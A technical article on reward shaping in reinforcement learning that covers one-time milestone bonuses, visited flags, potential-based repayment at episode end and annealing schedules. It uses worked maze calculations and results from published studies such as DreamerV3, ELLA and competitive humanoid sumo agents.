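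In the experiments, both groups of agents could see the machine state but only one reused experience, so the comparison measures the benefit of reuse rather than of the flag. Across 60 runs in a grid-world office with four delivery and patrol tasks, the agents that reused experience quickly learned to solve all four optimally, well ahead of ordinary Q-learning. The gap was larger in a crafting game with ten tasks, where ordinary Q-learning made little progress.

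The largest difference was for a simulated running robot that received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With reuse, it averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training, while the same learning method without reuse was no better than random after 30 million steps, or more than three days of computation. When the robot overshoots one point while aiming for the other, reuse lets it learn about both halves of the lap from that experience.

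Reuse helped much less when the robot had to pass four intermediate points and received a reward of 1,000 only at the fifth. Relabelling a move can't produce a reward the robot has never come close to earning. Some runs reached the end in 120 steps, but the results were unreliable. A hierarchical method, which trained a separate policy for each stage and gave it a bonus for reaching the next one, finished in under 90 steps. On the lap task, that method completed only about six laps because each stage policy ran at full speed to its own target and left the robot badly placed to turn round.

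The extra updates also take time. In the crafting game, training on all ten tasks took 49.2 minutes with reuse and 1.3 minutes without. The difference was smaller for a single task in a game with moving balls, which took 3.4 hours with reuse and 3.1 without, because the graphics processor could handle much of the extra work in parallel. A reward with ten unordered milestones would turn each move into as many as 1,024 experiences, so a designer might have to use only a sample of them.

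### Minecraft with the record, Crafter without it

Well-known systems differ in whether the agent can see which milestones it has reached. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called DreamerV3 to find diamonds in Minecraft. The agent earned a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode, from a log through various tools to a diamond. Its inputs included an image of the game, a list of what it was carrying, and the largest number of each item it had held so far in the episode. The researchers included these maximums specifically to show the agent which milestones it had reached.

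The maximum number of each item held so far works as a visited flag, but the current inventory would not. An agent that turns its only log into planks has no logs left, just like an agent that has never found one, yet it has already collected the log bonus. Its maximum for logs is 1, while the other agent's is 0. Twelve milestones could produce 4,096 combinations of flags, but the crafting rules fix much of the order, so most never occur.

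After 100 million steps, DreamerV3 averaged a return of 9.1, compared with 7.1 for the best of three other methods. All ten training runs found at least one diamond, although by the end only 0.4% of episodes produced one. These results do not show how much the record helped. In the ablations they describe, Hafner and colleagues removed parts of the learning algorithm one at a time but did not change the agent's inputs.

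*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simpler, two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, and the agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. The agent sees only a small image of its surroundings and its inventory. The environment counts the achievements, but the rules forbid the agent from seeing those counts.

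Some achievements leave a visible trace, such as obtaining a tool that stays in the inventory, but others, such as defeating a zombie, may leave none. The first victory over a zombie can earn a point, while later fights earn no further bonus and may reduce the agent's health. The screen can look the same before and after that first victory, so an agent that acts only on the current image has to treat the two situations alike.

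Agents can still learn the game despite this. Hafner's best agent in 2021 had an average return of 9.0, while human experts averaged 14.3, or about 65% of the 22 points available for achievements. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports an agent that reached 69.66% of the maximum reward in a fast near-copy of the game, also after one million steps. Agents can probably still learn because much of the rewarded behaviour stays useful after the bonus is gone. For example, the agent still has to drink to survive, and it needs more wood for later tools. A flag matters most when the agent should behave differently after collecting the bonus, as it should in the dead end of the maze.

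Both games also give a small repeatable reward for regaining health and an equal penalty for losing it. The amount is 0.1 per health point in Crafter and was 0.01 per heart for the Minecraft agent. An agent therefore gains nothing by getting hurt and healing again, so no flag is needed to avoid the kind of healing exploit that Pleines and colleagues found in Pokémon.

### Memory as a substitute

An agent with memory could keep track of the visit without a flag. A recurrent neural network passes a summary of earlier observations from one step to the next, and that summary could include whether the agent has already visited the checkpoint. The designer then doesn't need to add a flag to the state, but the network has to learn to retain this information.

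DreamerV3 has a memory of this kind. It learns a world model, a network that predicts future observations and rewards, and chooses actions using the model's internal summary. Predicting a one-time bonus correctly requires information about whether the agent has already collected it, so training encourages the model to keep that information. But the model trains on sequences of 64 steps, while a Minecraft episode can last 36,000. The program stores the summary with each past experience, which lets information carry over between sequences, but this only indirectly trains the model to retain information about an event many thousands of steps earlier.

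*TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that poor long-term memory may explain why DreamerV3 finds diamonds only occasionally. The agent is unlikely to be forgetting milestones, because it receives a complete record of them at every step. It more plausibly forgets where it has already searched, since it receives no record of that.

To test whether a record of visits in the state improves learning, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained agents on the same bonuses with and without it. One bonus was 1 for the first visit to each location and 0 afterwards. Another fell gradually as visits accumulated. In mazes with no goal, the agents with the record generally explored more of the map.

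They also used a maze whose goal was 75 correct moves away. Without any bonus, the agents never reached it during training. Three learning methods came close to the best possible result, but only when the agents had both the bonus and the record. One of the three used a recurrent network, which in principle could have learned to keep count itself, but its memory did not fully replace the record.

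This is good evidence that the information helps, but it doesn't directly test a milestone flag. The record covered every location, so it also showed the agent where it had not yet been. A single bit for one checkpoint contains much less information and should be easier for a recurrent network to retain. The benefit of a flag may well be smaller in a task with a few milestones, particularly if they lie on the agent's route anyway.

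### When the flag is missing after training

A policy that uses a flag needs it whenever it acts. This is easy to provide in a game if the same wrapper keeps running. It may be harder for a robot that has only a camera after training in a simulator that detected milestones perfectly. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a later Minecraft agent that learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and received only the raw pixels of the screen, without the list of items.

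Leaving the missing flag at 0 can bring the loop back. In the maze, the trained agent walks to the checkpoint and steps out again. Because the flag is still 0, the agent's policy takes it back in. It can repeat this forever without reaching the goal, even though it behaved well during training.

Setting the flag permanently to 1 works much better in this case. The agent acts as if it had already collected the bonus and takes the direct route to the goal. More generally, a designer who wants the task done without detours for bonuses could mark every milestone's bonus as collected after training.

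However, the agent must have learned what to do at the start when f = 1. In the maze it has, because it passes through the start with f = 1 on its way back from the checkpoint. In a longer task, it might never have been at the start with every flag set, and a neural network could behave unpredictably there. To prepare for this, the designer can start some training episodes with the flags already at 1. Reusing experience across flag values also helps, since it trains the agent on combinations it has not encountered.

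The network can also learn to use the flag as a substitute for other information. If the agent earns a bonus for picking up a key, the flag and the key always appear together during training. The network may then learn to send the agent to the locked door whenever the flag is 1, without checking whether the agent has the key. Setting the flag to 1 from the start would send the agent to a door it cannot open. Training with the flag and the key in different combinations would break this link, but the designer has to do this before removing the flag.

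## What a one-time bonus still distorts

A visited flag removes the loop at the checkpoint, but the bonus still changes which route is best. In the maze, the best route with the bonus detours through the dead end and reaches the goal on move 10 instead of move 6, although the detour doesn't help with the task.

### How large a bonus causes a detour

Keep λ = 1 and call the bonus b. The detour is worth

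0.99b + 10 × 0.99⁹ = 0.99b + 9.14,

and the direct route is worth 9.51 whatever the bonus. The two are equal when b is about 0.38. A larger bonus sends the agent into the dead end, and a smaller one leaves the direct route best.

The same comparison works for any detour. Suppose the direct route reaches a goal worth B on move n, and a detour collects the bonus on move m but delays the goal by k moves. The detour pays when

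λb > Bγⁿ⁻ᵐ(1 − γᵏ).

For a short detour of k extra moves, 1 − γᵏ is close to k(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, each extra move reduces the goal's discounted value by about 1%, so a bonus worth a few per cent of the goal can make a detour of a few moves worthwhile. With its bonus of 1, the maze agent would enter a dead end up to five moves deep.

To be safe, a bonus must be too small to justify even the shortest useless detour. If the checkpoint were one move off the route, a bonus of 0.19 would be enough to make the agent visit it. The safe limit is lower when the goal is farther away, because a distant goal is worth less at the start. If the goal were 200 moves away, the original four-move detour would be worth taking for a bonus of only 0.05. Without discounting, the right-hand side of the rule is zero, so any bonus justifies a detour of any length that still leaves time to finish. A task reward of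 −c per move would penalize delay again, and the undiscounted detour would then be worth taking only if λb were more than ck.

### A bonus that the agent has to pay back

Potential-based shaping leaves the best route unchanged, and a one-time bonus is closely related to it. Once the flag is part of the state, the designer can define a potential on it:

Φ(s, f) = b × f, with Φ = 0 when the episode ends.

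The usual formula, γΦ(next state) − Φ(state), then produces these shaping rewards:

- γb on the move that first enters the checkpoint;
- −(1 − γ)b on every later move except the last, a small holding cost;
- −b on the last move of the episode, the final repayment.

The bonus works like a loan, with the holding cost as interest. If the agent enters the checkpoint on move m and the episode ends on move N, the discounted total is

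γᵐb − b(γᵐ − γᴺ⁻¹) − γᴺ⁻¹b = 0.

In the maze with b = 1, the agent receives 0.980 for entering the checkpoint on move 2. It then loses 0.067 in penalties for holding the bonus over moves 3 to 9, and 0.914 when the bonus is taken back on move 10. These losses cancel the bonus, apart from rounding. The detour is now worth only its task reward of 9.14, so the direct route is best again.

An ordinary one-time bonus is the same scheme without the deductions, so the agent keeps the whole bonus. (The agent also receives b instead of γb, but the designer can match the two by setting the potential to b/γ.) Restoring only the per-step deductions would not fix the problem. If one more per-step deduction replaced the final deduction that takes back the bonus, the detour would still be worth 10.04.

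The flag only summarizes what happened earlier in the episode, and the potential can depend on that history directly. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this argument for ordered subgoals, with a potential that takes the full list of visited states as input. Forbes and colleagues extend the idea to potentials that depend on any set of variables.

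### Why the end of the episode matters

For years, researchers paid little attention to the final repayment. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed what happens without it. Over an episode of N moves, the shaped return is

task return + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state).

Only the middle term, which is left over at the end, differs between policies. In Grześ's example, an agent can end the episode at a goal with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or at one with no reward and a potential of 1,000. For any γ above about 0.1, the agent prefers the goal with no reward.

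Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move. That doesn't work, because the same imbalance can arise one step before the end. A one-time bonus has roughly the same effect as Grześ's suggestion, since the agent keeps what it has collected when it reaches the goal.

The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. Otherwise, an agent could collect a bonus and let time run out before a penalty cancels it. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

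The leftover term can also lead a group of agents to a bad outcome. Grześ describes a game in which two agents each choose an action on two successive moves, and failing to coordinate gives them a reward of −10. If the game ends at the failed outcome and that outcome has a large enough potential, both agents choose to go there, and neither can do better by changing only its own actions.

### When no repayment is needed

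Some tasks don't need the repayment. Grześ shows that without discounting, giving all the goals the same potential does no harm if every policy being compared eventually reaches a goal, because every policy's return rises by the same amount. For one-time bonuses, the equivalent condition is that every route being compared passes the same milestones. If the only way out of a building is through a locked door, a bonus for picking up its only key adds the same amount to every successful route. Google Research Football achieves something similar by awarding any uncollected checkpoint rewards when a team scores.

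With discounting, the timing of the bonus also matters. Suppose either of two keys opens the door. The agent can get the first key on move 2 and reach the goal on move 10, or get the second key on move 6 and reach the goal on move 9. If the goal is worth 10 and γ = 0.99, a key bonus above 2.37 gives the slower route the higher discounted return, because the agent receives the bonus sooner.

This can't happen if each milestone is a single place that every route must pass, in the same order. Zhai and colleagues prove that the agent then follows the shortest path to the goal in an environment without randomness. The agent does best by taking the shortest way to each milestone, and those stretches together make up the shortest route.

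### Why designers leave out the repayment

The repayment preserves the best policy, but it can mislead an agent that is still learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows how this depends on the agent's initial value estimates. Suppose all estimates start at zero, and the agent has collected bonuses with a total potential of 12 before it first reaches a goal worth 10. The last move gives a reward of 10 − 12 = −2, so reaching the goal looks worse than untried actions, which are still valued at zero.

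More training should correct the mistake, because avoiding the goal forever would incur holding costs totalling 12. But the agent may avoid the goal for a long time first. To prevent this when the estimates start at zero, the designer has to keep the potential of the state just before the goal below the reward for reaching the goal.

Negative potentials cause the opposite problem, because resetting them to zero at the end of an episode gives the agent a positive reward. Any way of ending the episode can then look attractive, including a fall. Müller and Kudenko also tried to improve learning by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. They warn that the resulting jump in potential at the end of an episode can draw agents towards bad endings or drive them away from good ones.

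Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, found similar problems in five simulated tasks in which an agent had to reach any requested goal. A planner supplied intermediate goals during training. The potential-based version struggled in environments where the agent could end an episode by reaching a terminal state. A version that removed the misleading rewards at those states had no guarantee about the best policy, but it performed well in every task except AntMaze, where a four-legged robot moves through a maze.

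The paper's own method, which rewards each intermediate goal only until the agent reaches it and never subtracts that reward later, had the best average result. All the methods used the same hand-made planner, so the differences did not come from better plans. But because the planner gave sensible routes, there were few useless detours for a bonus to encourage. The results are therefore weak evidence about badly placed milestones like the one in the maze.

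### Several routes to the goal

Most tasks can be completed by more than one route, and the routes often have different milestones. Zhai and colleagues studied this case for milestones that the agent can visit only once. Let B be the reward for the goal, B_I the reward for each milestone, and h the smallest number of steps between two milestones or between a milestone and the goal.

They first ask when an agent that can't yet reach the goal directly will head for the nearest milestone. This is how it learns quickly, since it needs reward information from only a short distance away. Their theorem guarantees this behaviour if

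γ + γʰ ≤ 1 and B/B_I < 1/(1 − γʰ).

The goal must not be worth much more than a milestone, or the agent might skip the nearest milestone for one that leads to the goal sooner.

These conditions are restrictive. At γ = 0.9, the milestones would have to be at least 22 steps apart, and the goal could be worth only about 1.1 times as much as a milestone. At γ = 0.99, the milestones would have to be at least 459 steps apart. No rewards satisfy the range the theorem gives for γ + γʰ > 1, because its lower limit is always above its upper limit. Zhai and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and agents in their experiments succeeded even when the conditions were far from met.

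Another theorem covers an agent that can reach the goal without passing any more milestones. Suppose the goal is d steps away and the nearest milestone is d_I steps away. When the goal is worth enough compared with a milestone (B/B_I at least 1/(1 − γʰ)), the agent takes the shortest path to the goal if

γᵈB > γ^(d_I) × (B_I + γʰB) and d < d_I + h − 1.

The first condition compares going straight to the goal with collecting one more milestone and reaching the goal h steps later. If γ = 0.9, h = 5, the milestone reward is 2 and the goal is worth 10, the theorem guarantees the shortest path when the goal is at most two steps further away than the nearest milestone. Raising the goal's value to 1,000 increases that limit to three steps.

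The two theorems imply conflicting choices of reward size. Large milestone rewards help the agent find a path to the goal by leading it from one milestone to the next, while a large goal reward helps it prefer the shortest path. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid. After one or two sweeps of value iteration, the agent reaches the goal by a longer path through nearby milestones. With more sweeps and suitable rewards, it switches to the shortest path.

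They then tested the trade-off in a nine-by-nine grid with three routes to the goal, each blocked by locked doors. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. Agents received a reward of 2 for each key they picked up and each door they opened, and either 10 or 1,000 for reaching the goal. They trained 100 Q-learning agents for each goal reward, at γ = 0.9.

| Training episodes | Successes, goal worth 10 | Average steps | Successes, goal worth 1,000 | Average steps |
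|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 95.5 | 71% | 84.4 |
| 150 | 99% | 24.7 | 100% | 22.5 |
| 750 | 100% | 22.9 | 100% | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 100% | 23.4 | 100% | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 100% | 24.0 | 100% | 12.2 |

With a goal worth 10, every agent ended up on a 24-step route and collected bonuses worth 12, or six keys and doors. Between 350 and 3,150 episodes, the average route grew slightly, from 22.7 steps to 24.0, as the agents got better at maximising the reward they were given. Discounting reduces the goal's value from 3.14 at the end of the short route to 0.89 at the end of the long one, but the extra bonuses more than make up for this loss of 2.25. With a goal worth 1,000, the loss is 225, which is more than any set of keys and doors could make up for.

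Raising the goal reward a hundredfold has the same effect on the best policy as cutting the bonuses to a hundredth. In this grid, agents learned to succeed reliably no more slowly with the larger reward, but they needed more than 1,000 further episodes to settle on the shortest route. Three deep-learning methods also took the shortest successful route when the goal reward was 1,000 and a longer one when it was 10.

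Another approach builds the cost of delay into the potential. Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, asked a large language model to divide a task into K ordered stages. They gave a state in stage k at time t the potential

Φ = −t/(Tk),

where T is the maximum length of the episode. The potential falls as time passes, and moving to a later stage makes that penalty smaller. If the potential stays in place at the goal, Grześ's leftover term is not zero, but here it helps. For a goal worth 1 that the agent reaches after H moves, the part of the return that depends on the route is γᴴ(1 − H/(TK)), which falls as H rises. Shorter successful routes therefore still score higher.

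Gu and colleagues trained agents from recorded data in four navigation tasks. These agents succeeded more often and took shorter paths than agents trained with competing methods, and they still performed well when the order of the stages was partly wrong. The method assumes that every successful route passes through all the stages in order, so it does not address the hardest part of the several-routes problem.

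### Agents that collect every bonus and never finish

A detour wastes time, but the agent still completes the task. With enough milestones, even a perfect learner may never complete it. Suppose the dead end in the maze were a long corridor with a new checkpoint every second move. Each checkpoint is worth 1 and can be collected only once, and the episode stops after 100 moves. An agent that keeps walking down the corridor collects 50 bonuses, worth 31.54 after discounting. If it turns back early enough to reach the goal, it collects at most 23 bonuses, for a discounted total of 22.19 including the goal. The best policy for the combined reward therefore never reaches the goal, even though the flags work perfectly and the agent never repeats a bonus.

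An agent can also get stuck this way when finishing would be better. Early in training, it might reach the goal by the direct route in only one episode out of ten and earn nothing in the others, for an average return of 0.95. Going to the original checkpoint and stopping there would earn 0.99 every time. With the one-time bonus, a policy that never succeeds can therefore have a higher return than one that sometimes does, and a learner that improves its policy in small steps may settle on the one that never succeeds.

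Full repayment removes both problems, because an agent that collects bonuses without finishing gains nothing from them. But it also removes the reward for partial progress in failed episodes, which is often what the designer wanted. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) compromises by taking back the bonuses only when the agent succeeds.

The agents followed written instructions in BabyAI, a simulated grid world with rooms, doors and coloured objects. An instruction might be to put a red ball next to a blue box, and the agent received a task reward only when it did so. The method added a bonus for completing simpler instructions along the way, such as going to the red ball. One classifier, trained in advance on examples, classified whether the agent had completed a simple instruction. Another learned during the agent's training which simple instructions were relevant to the main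 task. The agent could earn a bonus of λ for each relevant instruction at most once per episode.

When the agent completed the main task on move N, the program subtracted λ/γᴺ⁻ᵗ from the last reward for each bonus collected on move t. The subtraction is larger than the bonus to make up for the extra discounting, so the two cancel exactly. In the maze, an agent that took the detour would lose 1.08 at the goal, leaving a return of 9.14, and the direct route would be best. But an agent that visited the checkpoint and failed to reach the goal would keep the 0.99 from the bonus.

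The agent must not be able to profit by failing on purpose, so Mirchandani and colleagues also limit the bonus:

λ < γᴴr_H / n.

Here H is the time limit, r_H is the task reward for succeeding at the last possible moment, and n is the number of simple instructions. Collecting every bonus without finishing is then worth less than the latest possible success. In the corridor of 50 checkpoints, the bonus limit would be 0.073 per checkpoint. With the original bonus of 1, the agent would still do best to collect all 50 bonuses and fail the task.

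The limit can be too strict to be useful. In one of Mirchandani and colleagues' single-room tasks, the agent had 128 moves and there were 36 simple instructions. A success on the last move earned 2, and an almost immediate one earned close to 20. The formula would require each bonus to be below about 0.015. They suggest using a better estimate of how long the task takes or how many simple instructions an episode really offers. This allows larger bonuses, which can speed up learning.

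They compared their method with ordinary training and with an earlier way of rewarding agents from language, using three runs per method in six environments. Their agents learned faster in four of them. The gain was larger with two rooms than with one, and the bonuses also helped agents learn to find a key before trying a locked door. In the fifth environment, where the simple instructions were nearly as hard as the main tasks, the bonuses neither helped nor hurt. In the sixth, which had over 1.5 million possible instructions, the gain was small because instructions rarely repeated and it was hard for the program to learn which bonuses were relevant.

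The method also needs a reliable way to detect milestones. Mirchandani and colleagues normally trained the first classifier on 15,000 examples, but 2,000 worked as well. The agents learned less well when it was trained on 500. With 100, the classifier was right only 66% of the time, and the agents failed to learn properly. The experiments show that the complete method works, but they do not separate the effect of subtracting bonuses from that of giving them.

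The proof shows that a one-time bonus preserves the best policies when the agent can complete the task, but the bonus can still change how other policies rank. An agent that always stops at the maze checkpoint still scores 0.99, more than the 0.95 scored by one that reaches the goal directly in a tenth of its episodes. The proof also assumes that a good policy can succeed with certainty. If even the best policy rarely succeeded, an agent could still score higher by collecting every bonus and then failing.

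### Potentials based on the whole of training

A milestone flag resets to zero at the start of each episode. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) instead studies potentials that can depend on everything the agent has experienced since training began. In one example, the potential is n, the number of different states the agent has ever visited. A move to a new state then earns γ(n + 1) − n, and any other move earns −(1 − γ)n. Moving to a new state always earns γ more, which gives the agent a reason to explore.

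In a finite environment, the agent eventually runs out of new states. The shaping reward is then the same for every move, so it no longer favours any action. Lidayan and colleagues prove a more general result. If the potential never falls during training and has an upper limit, then for any small amount ε there is a point after which the potential rises by no more than ε. After that point, a policy that is best for the shaped reward is within ε of the best possible task return.

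The guarantee applies only after some unspecified point late in training. In a large game, an agent could still be finding new states when training stops, and as long as it is finding them, the bonus may lead it away from the goal. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the best policy for the shaped reward.

The proof also requires all episodes to be the same length. Once an agent has visited 100 states at γ = 0.99, every further move lowers its reward by 1. The agent could avoid this penalty by ending the episode early, even in a bad way. Lidayan and colleagues deal with this by adding the shaping rewards for the missing moves to the reward for the last move.

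They tested the idea on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to reach a flag on a hill. The task reward is −1 per move, and an episode lasts at most 200 moves. When they rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom of the valley, the agents learned to climb but avoided the flag, because reaching it would end the episode and the rewards. An ordinary potential based on the current distance prevented this but did not speed up learning, perhaps because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. With a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, the agents learned to reach the flag sooner and did not exploit the reward.

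Another of their experiments compares a bonus with and without the deductions. They trained a program to work out, in each new game, which of two slot machines was better. One machine paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%, and the program had ten pulls per game. To discourage needless switching, they based the bonus on how many times the program had pulled whichever machine paid out first. When they used this count as a potential, with the deductions, the program learned a good strategy faster and still reached the best one. When they used it as a plain bonus, the program learned to stick with the first machine that paid out, even if it was the worse one, and never reached the best strategy.

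Forbes and colleagues cancel the accumulated shaping reward at the end of an episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that what an agent has learned about its environment keeps its value when the next episode begins. Each position suits a different kind of milestone. An agent that picks up a key loses it when the environment resets, so cancelling the bonus is appropriate, but if the agent has discovered where the key is, it can use that knowledge in every later episode.

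## Decaying the shaping weight to zero during training

Instead of repairing the bonus, a designer can anneal it, which means lowering the shaping weight during training, usually to zero. The agent then starts with guidance and finishes with the task reward alone. Annealing is easy to add to existing code and needs no potential function, milestone record or end-of-episode deduction. But the agent still benefits from the exploit early in training, so the result depends on how much training it gets after that benefit ends.

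### Four schedules and a cross-fade

In training episode k, the agent receives

R′ = R + λ(k)F.

Designers mostly choose λ(k) from a few simple forms:

- A linear schedule lowers the weight by the same amount each episode, λ(k) = λ₀(1 − k/K), and keeps it at zero after episode K.
- An exponential schedule multiplies the weight by a number slightly below 1 each episode, λ(k) = λ₀ρᵏ. The weight drops quickly at first but never quite reaches zero.
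- A stepwise schedule keeps the weight at λ₀ until episode K and then switches it to zero, or lowers it in several jumps.
- A success-triggered schedule lowers the weight as the agent gets better at the task. One version is λ = λ₀(1 − p), where p is the share of recent episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

Some researchers fade the task reward in while they fade the shaping reward out:

R′ = αF + (1 − α)R, with α falling from 1 to 0.

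Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so this cross-fade is equivalent to using a shaping weight of α/(1 − α). The weight is 9 at α = 0.9 and 1 at α = 0.5. The task reward therefore has very little relative weight at the start of a cross-fade.

### When looping stops being the best policy

Take the maze with its original, repeatable bonus. At weight λ, the loop is worth 49.75λ and the direct route is worth 9.51. They are equal when

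λ = 9.51 / 49.75 = 0.19.

If the weight falls linearly from 1 to 0, a perfect learner would keep stepping in and out of the checkpoint until the weight reaches 0.19, about 81% of the way through the schedule. With a cross-fade, this loop remains the best policy until α falls to 0.16, about 84% of the way through.

The threshold is lower when the goal is farther away. If the direct route took 200 moves, it would be worth only 1.35, and the loop would stay best until λ fell to 0.027, which is 97% of the way through a linear schedule. Tasks with distant goals, which most need shaping, therefore leave the agent the least time to recover from it.

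The table applies several schedules to the original maze, with 10,000 episodes of training.

| Schedule | Loop is best until episode | Episodes left |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, from 1 to 0 over all 10,000 episodes | 8,088 | 1,912 |
| Linear, from 1 to 0 over the first 1,500 | 1,213 | 8,787 |
| Linear, from 0.25 to 0 over all 10,000 | 2,354 | 7,646 |
| Exponential from 1, halving every 1,000 | 2,387 | 7,613 |
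| Stepwise, from 1 to 0 at episode 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The exponential schedule never reaches zero, but the agent trains below the threshold for four times as many episodes as it does with the linear schedule that ends at zero. Starting the full-length linear schedule at 0.25 has nearly the same effect. The number of episodes below the threshold matters more than how long or how smoothly the weight falls.

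Designers usually don't know the threshold, because calculating it requires the value of the best exploit, so they can't simply choose a constant weight below it. Annealing to zero avoids this problem because the weight eventually falls below every such threshold, including the ones for detours. If the checkpoint gave its bonus only once per episode, the detour through the dead end would stop being worthwhile at a weight of 0.38, which a linear decay from 1 reaches 62% of the way through.

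A small remaining weight can do only limited damage to the best policy. Let π* be the best policy for the task reward and π the best policy for the combined reward, and let J_R and J_F be a policy's total discounted task and shaping rewards. Since π does at least as well as π* on the combined reward,

J_R(π*) − J_R(π) ≤ λ[J_F(π) − J_F(π*)].

In the maze, no policy can collect more than 49.75 in shaping reward, so at λ = 0.01 the best policy for the combined reward gives up at most 0.50 of task return. An exponential schedule can therefore work without ever reaching zero, although setting the small remaining weight to zero at the end has no downside and ensures that the best policy for the combined reward is also the best for the task.

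The analysis above concerns the best policy, which the agent may not have learned. An agent that has spent 8,000 episodes in the side passage may never have reached the goal. When the weight falls below 0.19, the only change it experiences is slightly less reward per lap. Once the weight is zero, the agent gets no reward and faces the original sparse-reward problem, possibly with a strong habit of walking the wrong way.

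### Wrestlers that learned only to stand

The clearest published case of annealing a shaping reward that agents exploited comes from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to compete against each other in sports. In the sumo game, an agent won by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a ring. In a penalty shootout, one humanoid tried to kick a ball past another.

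Winning gave a reward of 1,000 and losing gave −1,000. An untrained humanoid can barely stand, so it almost never wins by moving at random. The researchers therefore added a dense reward, given on every step, for basics such as staying upright, moving forward and getting close to the ball. They gradually replaced it with the competition reward over 500 training iterations, or 1,000 for the shootout, with 409,600 steps of experience per iteration. The dense reward typically lasted for only 10 to 15% of training.

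For comparison, other agents trained on the sum of the two rewards throughout. The sumo agents in this group learned to stand up and move towards the centre of the ring. In the shootout, the defender learned to stay upright but not to defend. The kicker carried the ball towards the goal with its body instead of kicking it, and a defender trained with annealing could easily stop this.

The reward formulas explain much of this. A sumo humanoid received 5 for every step it was upright, and lost more reward the farther it was from the centre. At the discount factor of 0.995, receiving 5 per step indefinitely is worth 1,000, as much as an immediate win. Each agent lost 1,000 for a draw, but discounting reduces a penalty that arrives at the end of a long match. The kicker lost more reward the farther it was from the ball and the farther the ball was from the goal. Carrying the ball kept the kicker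 close to it and brought it nearer the goal.

Bansal and colleagues then played the two groups against each other, averaging the results over 800 games at various points in training. The agents trained with the annealed reward won by a clear margin. They had also developed skills that no term in the dense reward described. Some humanoids learned a stable fighting stance and used their heads to knock opponents over, while kickers moved quickly from side to side to fool the defender. The agents still needed the dense reward at the start, because they could not find the competition reward without it.

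This is good evidence for removing the dense reward, but part of the margin may have another cause. If the agents with the permanent reward practised against one another, they had weak opponents as well as a poor reward. The annealed agents also lost the dense reward early in training, before they had spent long learning to stand still. The experiment shows that annealing can prevent an exploit from taking over, which is easier than undoing one the agent has long practised.

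Later work on similar games used a much longer decay. In *CompetEvo* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), agents adjusted the size and shape of their legs as well as their tactics. They first trained in basic movement for about 100 rounds, which also discouraged odd behavior, such as a spider-like agent jumping over its opponent to avoid a fight. The researchers then gradually replaced the shaping reward with the competition reward over 1,000 rounds, which was all of training in a race to reach a line behind the opponent and half of training in sumo.

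If the maze's threshold applied to the race, the reward would favour the real task only in the last 160 rounds. Huang and colleagues did not compare schedules, so their results cannot show whether the longer decay did any harm.

### Temporary rewards in a simulated kitchen

Annealing is also common in research on cooperation, where researchers worry less about exploits than about whether the agents will learn anything at all. A standard test is Overcooked, based on a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks must put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, collect the soup and deliver it, and only the delivery earns a task reward.

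*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) added shaping rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while soup was cooking, and collecting soup with a dish, and lowered all three linearly to zero. The paper does not state the amounts, but *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports a typical set-up in which an onion in the pot gives 3 and a delivery gives 20, so three onions earn the team almost half as much as delivering the soup.

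For agents that trained in small groups, Carroll and colleagues decayed the shaping reward to zero by 38% of the way through training in one kitchen and 88% in another, with the other three kitchens in between. They did not test whether these choices mattered.

They report no exploit either. A pot takes only three onions, so the agents have to collect the soup before they can earn the onion reward from that pot again. The dish reward looks easier to abuse, because an agent might put a dish down and pick it up again while the soup cooks, unless the code prevents it. Even so, a team that did this would lose the reward of 20 for every soup it failed to deliver.

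Shaping did not prevent a different kind of shortcut. When the researchers trained an agent with a competent model of a human player from the start, in most kitchens the agent tended to let the model do all the work. Both players share the task reward, so the agent earned it without learning to cook. They solved this by first training the agent with a copy of itself, then gradually replacing the copy with the human model. They annealed the training partner as they did the shaping reward, using an easier set-up to teach a skill and then removing it.

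*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much temporary shaping helps in this game. Agents were trained with HSP and MEP, two established methods for teaching an agent to work with unfamiliar partners, each with and without the annealed rewards. The table gives the agents' average task reward per episode with partners they had not met in training.

| Kitchen | HSP, annealed shaping | HSP, task reward only | MEP, annealed shaping | MEP, task reward only |
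|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 41.1 | 10.2 | 40.3 | 4.6 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 29.4 | −1.9 | 16.6 | 5.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 21.4 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Bothway Coordination | 55.0 | 41.8 | 22.8 | 13.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 134.0 | 130.9 | 127.4 | 133.5 |

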